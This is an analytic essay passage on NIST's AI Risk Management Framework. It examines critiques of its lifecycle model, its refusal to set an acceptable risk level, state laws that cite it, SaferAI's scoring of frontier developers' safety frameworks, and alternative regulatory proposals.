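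The Center for Inclusive Change raised another objection in *AI Actors Across the AI Lifecycle*, a comment on a 2022 draft of the framework. It argued that NIST's figure suited a customer who commissions a system and works on it with the developer, as a health insurer might, but suited buyers of off-the-shelf products, such as a background-check system, much less well. The center proposed separate tracks for buyers and developers. The buyer's track started with procurement, when the buyer would see a demonstration, review independent audits and negotiate terms. Deployment, monitoring and managing adverse incidents followed.

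The draft figure already included buyers to some extent, listing procurement experts at the deployment stage. Version 1.0 also describes procurement tasks in the appendix and covers third-party risks in the Core. NIST can fairly reply that it sorts people by task, so buyers can pick out the tasks that apply to them. But it didn't adopt the separate tracks or make procurement a stage. It also dropped the word "acquisition", which the August 2022 draft had included, from its description of the primary audience. That seems a mistake, since a hospital has the most leverage over a vendor before it signs the contract, and it has usually signed by deployment.

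Kroll and colleagues also object that the AI field in general turns to technical experts for answers to social problems. NIST has a decent defense, because its lists of actors include sociocultural analysts, human factors specialists and affected communities. But being listed doesn't give people influence, and in the draft figure, sociocultural analysts were only consulted when a team built a model. Kroll and colleagues cite a 2025 study of the US AI industry, which found that outside participation usually began late, focused on commercially useful concerns and rarely included affected people who weren't users.

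Wikipedia offers a better precedent. Members of its community helped audit test versions of ORES, a set of machine-learning models used on the site, and could also tune its parameters and relabel its training data. Kroll and colleagues credit this involvement, which went well beyond consultation, with resolving many biases and errors. However, Wikipedia's volunteers already ran much of the site, a role that patients don't have in a hospital.

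### What the revision could change

In 2025 the White House ordered the removal of the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Version 1.0 doesn't contain the terms "misinformation" or "climate change", but it does mention diversity, equity and inclusion. Besides the line on experts in the appendix on actors, the clearest example is the third category under "govern", which makes "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" a priority.

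Other passages recommend demographic diversity without using the full phrase. In the chapter on audience, NIST hopes for "demographically and disciplinarily diverse teams", and similar wording appears under "govern" and "map" and in the appendices on actors' tasks and on how people work with AI. Deleting only "demographically" would keep the advice to mix disciplines on a team, such as doctors and engineers. Deleting the whole category under "govern" would do more damage, because it would also remove an unrelated subcategory on defining who oversees an AI system.

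It is uncertain how much the advice on diverse teams contributes to safety. Kroll and colleagues argue that people with different backgrounds notice different hazards. Their example is the pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen. Most models are far less accurate on darker skin, an error that earlier researchers had deemed acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration issued a formal alert in 2021, and Black engineers did much of the work behind it. Kroll and colleagues also acknowledge that the link between diversity and safety needs more empirical study. NIST separately recommends using representative test data and breaking down accuracy by group. This could expose a similar error whoever is on the team, provided that someone thinks to compare results by skin tone.

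## Why the framework sets no acceptable level of risk

A team can measure its model's error by comparing accuracy across skin tones, but someone still has to decide how much error is acceptable. NIST leaves that decision to others, stating that the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

### Four terms that are easy to confuse

Risk tolerance is an organization's or AI actor's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. Take the hospital that buys an alert for patients who are getting worse. If its board will accept an alert that misses up to 10% of those patients, but no more, that is its tolerance. (A fuller statement would also cover how badly the missed patients suffer.)

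A risk threshold is a stated level at which someone must respond in a set way. The hospital might tell staff to suspend the alert and call the vendor whenever it misses more than 7% of deteriorating patients in a month. The threshold is lower than the tolerance because monthly counts are noisy and the hospital wants to act before it reaches its limit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, recommend a similar approach to developers of the most advanced models. A developer should first state the largest risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm, and then choose measurable indicators to keep the risk below that level by a margin. They argue that a company that states no tolerance still has one, but outsiders have to infer it from its safeguards.

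Residual risk is the risk that remains after risk treatment. If the vendor retrains the model and the alert still misses 5% of patients, the residual risk is the harm to that 5%. NIST uses this definition in Part 1, but in the Core it describes residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks, so it is unclear whether a risk reduced by half still counts.

Prioritization means deciding which risks to deal with first. The hospital doesn't need a risk tolerance to rank the alert above the software that schedules its cleaners, because it can know which risk is worse without knowing whether that risk is bad enough to stop using the system.

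Under one "measure" subcategory, an organization should show before deployment that a system's residual risk doesn't exceed the organization's risk tolerance. An organization with a high tolerance can pass this test easily.

### From thresholds to tolerance

NIST declined to set an acceptable level of risk from the first full draft onward, but it changed how it described the decision. The March 2022 draft had a section on risk thresholds, which it defined as values that set concrete decision points and trigger a response. NIST said it would not prescribe these thresholds. It said they should be set by policies and norms, which could come from system owners, industries, communities or regulators (who often act on behalf of individuals or society).

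In August NIST rewrote the section to focus on risk tolerance. Version 1.0 states only that the policies and norms of "policy makers" and other groups "can" influence tolerance, where earlier wording referred to regulators. NIST does use the word "threshold" in the chapter on trustworthy AI, but it wants people to use human judgment to choose the metrics for each characteristic and their precise threshold values.

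An outsider can check whether a hospital suspended its alert at 7%, but can't check the hospital's readiness to bear risk unless someone has written it down. Under the "map" function, NIST wants organizations to determine and document their tolerance, but it doesn't ask them to publish it or express it as a number.

### The case for leaving the level open

NIST tells organizations to follow existing regulations and guidelines on risk criteria and tolerance, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance only where no established guidelines exist. Those guidelines can come from a sector, a profession or the organization itself, so a company can rely on its own earlier rule instead of defining a new tolerance.

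NIST never presents its reasons for this arrangement as a single argument, but they form one. The first premise is that acceptable risk depends on context. A film recommender can be good even if it gets one suggestion in ten wrong, but a system that got one drug dose in ten wrong would kill people. The premise is true, but it only rules out setting a single level for every use. Aviation regulators routinely set levels by context. Under US guidance for large airliners, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft is tolerable only if it is expected about once in a billion flight hours or less, while minor failures may happen far more often.

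The second premise is that nobody has settled how to measure AI risk. A limit is of little use if two competent testers get different readings, as they did with Epic's sepsis model. The problem persists for frontier AI. When OpenAI proposed a federal framework for advanced AI in 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal gave far more detail on overriding state law than on measurement methods or threshold definitions. Still, poor measurement can also be a reason to set a strict limit, just as an engineer who isn't sure how much weight a bridge will carry builds it stronger.

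The last premise is the strongest. A voluntary text for every sector can't choose an acceptable level of risk for everyone, because the choice is partly political. Kaminski's warning about policy decisions that look technical applies here too, and Congress gave NIST no authority to make such decisions for patients, nurses and insurers. If NIST had published a number anyway, companies that disliked it could have ignored it, and others might have treated it as official permission to go up to the limit.

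Together these premises justify leaving out a universal number, but NIST says too little about how to find a reasonable one. It could have asked organizations to state the probability and severity of harm they accept, and to explain that choice to the people exposed to it, without choosing any level itself. NIST also admits that where the difficulties of specifying tolerance remain unresolved, there may be contexts in which a risk management framework "is not yet readily applicable", but it doesn't say whether an organization in such a context should wait or go ahead.

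### Priorities and the clause on stopping

NIST gives advice on ranking risks instead of setting an acceptable level. It argues that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, since some failures will happen anyway and the attempt uses up resources needed for worse risks. It advises organizations to give the most urgent attention to the risks they judge highest in a given context of use.

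As a rough starting point, the framework also suggests that a system may deserve higher initial priority if its training data includes sensitive data, such as personal information, or if its outputs affect people. A system that interacts only with other computer systems and has non-sensitive training data, such as measurements of the physical environment, may deserve lower initial priority. NIST adds that such systems can still cause harm indirectly. That caveat now looks more important than the guidance, because a software agent that moves money or changes code may interact almost entirely with other programs.

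In one place, NIST sets a limit instead of ranking risks. It writes that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" where risk is unacceptable, such as when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present.

The first two conditions are at least partly observable. A hospital, for example, can count injured patients. The third is harder to apply because, by NIST's definition of risk, even a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe counts as a catastrophic risk that is present. Read literally, the clause would stop work on any system with the slightest chance of causing a disaster, which can't be what NIST meant. Some likelihood must be low enough to ignore, but the framework sets no level, so readers can't tell from the text what it is.

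NIST doesn't define "catastrophic" either. The definition in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, covers foreseeable and material risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It sets a minimum size for the harm, but the word "material" leaves the required likelihood to judgment.

The organization applies the clause on unacceptable risk to itself. Under the Core, it decides whether development or deployment should proceed, and the executives responsible for that decision would also have to explain any revenue lost by stopping. In March 2022 NIST wrote more starkly that where a system presents unacceptable risk, the question is whether anyone should design, develop or deploy it at all. The final clause is more practical because it calls for a safe stop and allows work to resume, but it raises that question less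 directly.

### The people who bear the risk don't choose it

NIST defines risk tolerance as readiness to "bear" risk. That definition suits a firm that risks its own money, but it fits less well when a hospital decides how many deteriorating patients an alert may miss, because the patients bear most of that risk. As the chapter on audience shows, NIST does not entitle them to a part in the decision.

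Campaigners make a broader version of this complaint about advanced AI. In a September 16, 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They called voluntary transparency commitments a step forward, but said the companies decide how far those commitments go.

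The AI RMF lets companies set their own risk tolerance, but existing law takes precedence, which gives outsiders some protection. If a medical regulator limits how often a device may fail, a hospital can't use the AI RMF to excuse a higher rate. Courts can also make a company pay for harm to outsiders, which gives it a reason to choose a lower tolerance. Both protections are weakest for new uses of AI, where regulators have written few rules and victims may struggle to trace the harm to its source. NIST acknowledges part of this, writing that using the AI RMF alone won't provide the appropriate incentives.

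### Laws that refer to the framework

The lack of an acceptable level of risk becomes more awkward when a legislature gives a voluntary text legal weight. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company has a defense if it discovers a violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized risk management framework. The act refers to the profile's most recent version, so NIST can change what companies must do to qualify for this defense by revising the profile.

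The July 2024 profile suggests that organizations set minimum performance thresholds as part of approving deployment, and plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. A Texas court could therefore check whether a company had thresholds and a plan, but the profile contains no number for judging whether the thresholds were strict enough.

The lack of a set risk level probably causes limited problems in Texas, because the state's act itself forbids particular conduct, such as developing AI with the intent to incite people to harm themselves. The framework serves only as evidence that a company was trying to catch its mistakes.

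Colorado's original AI act, passed in 2024, relied on the framework more heavily. It required companies that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to run a risk management program, and it named the AI RMF as one standard for judging whether the program was reasonable. A company could also defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed a violation and complied with the framework. But Texas is the better current example, because Colorado's legislature replaced the act in May 2026, before those duties took effect, with a narrower law that focuses on notice to consumers and doesn't require a risk management program.

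California works around the lack of a NIST risk level by holding companies to their own documents. SB 53 requires large developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note that a company can face fines of up to $1 million for violating its own, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. This gives companies a reason to promise little. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, licensed outside verifiers would assess whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Someone would still have to define "acceptable", but the developer would not do so alone.

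### What frontier developers have written down

Letting organizations choose their own risk tolerance works only if they choose one. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, tested whether AI companies do this by assessing the safety frameworks of twelve of them. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For every score, they quoted the relevant text and explained their reasoning.

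Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

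Risk tolerance is in the last row, where even the best practices combined achieve little. Every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance. Many of their thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies also did not commit to actions as serious as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider" instead. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

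The scores describe documents, which may differ from what the companies do, and they record whether a commitment is present without judging its quality. Siméon Campos, one of the evaluators, also led the writing of the scheme from which the criteria came, so the companies were compared with the evaluators' idea of good practice. The evaluators acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field and that vague wording may be pragmatic while so much is uncertain. I expect a company that can't yet measure a risk to hedge instead of giving a precise probability, but uncertainty is a weaker explanation for leaving it unclear who has the final say on a pause.

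NIST isn't responsible for these documents, and a company that followed the AI RMF closely would have documented its risk tolerance. The evaluation still reflects badly on NIST's approach, which depends on organizations setting the tolerance that NIST declined to set. The companies whose models could cause the most harm had mostly put off setting one.

### How others fill the gap

The lightest remedy keeps NIST's structure but requires anyone who follows it to set limits on acceptable risk. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the AI RMF for developers of large general-purpose models. Its minimum expectations include setting "risk-tolerance thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks", with NIST's clause on stopping as the example. Under the profile, developers should check these thresholds whenever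 they decide whether to proceed with a major stage or investment, and should track important risks they can't yet measure. The profile, published by the University of California, Berkeley, is voluntary, like the NIST framework.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than the AI RMF. Its safety chapter is for providers of the most capable models, which the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. A signatory has to define measurable risk tiers based on what its model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and explain how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company has to act before proceeding, for instance by adding safeguards or holding back the model. Signing is optional, but it is a way to show compliance with binding law. A signatory also has to give the EU's AI Office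 the framework that sets out these tiers. The company still proposes the acceptable level of risk, but unlike under the AI RMF, a regulator sees it and can object.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees US national banks, took a different approach in November 2026. It gave its examiners a framework in which controls can become stricter as the potential consequences of failure grow. The framework includes illustrative risk tiers, and examiners can classify a use of AI by its consequences, how much freedom the bank gives it to act and how closely people oversee it, regardless of how sophisticated the model is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. These criteria are a better guide than NIST's suggestion to give a lower initial priority to systems that interact only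 with other computers.

The OCC doesn't require banks to set a separate tolerance for AI. If an AI system makes bad loans more likely, the bank should manage that risk as it manages its other credit risk. This matches NIST's principle of putting sector rules first, and banking has many such rules. An AI company would find this approach hard to copy because it has no comparable history of limits and examiners.

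*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, would take the decision away from companies altogether. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and agencies responsible for defense, intelligence and health would together define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish them. Federal examiners working inside the companies would then test whether each model's safeguards match its risk.

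This scale is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A hazard level describes how much damage something could do if controls failed, so assigning one doesn't require estimating the probability of a disaster, the hardest part of NIST's definition of risk to measure. The scale doesn't set an acceptable level of risk either, but it ties each degree of danger to safeguards that an examiner can check.

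The proposal addresses two of NIST's reasons for restraint fairly well. It covers a few hazards in one kind of system, so differences in context matter less, and the government would make the political choice openly. Measurement remains a problem. Nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a facility holds, which inspectors can determine. No one can measure as reliably how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and six months is a short time to find a way to do so.
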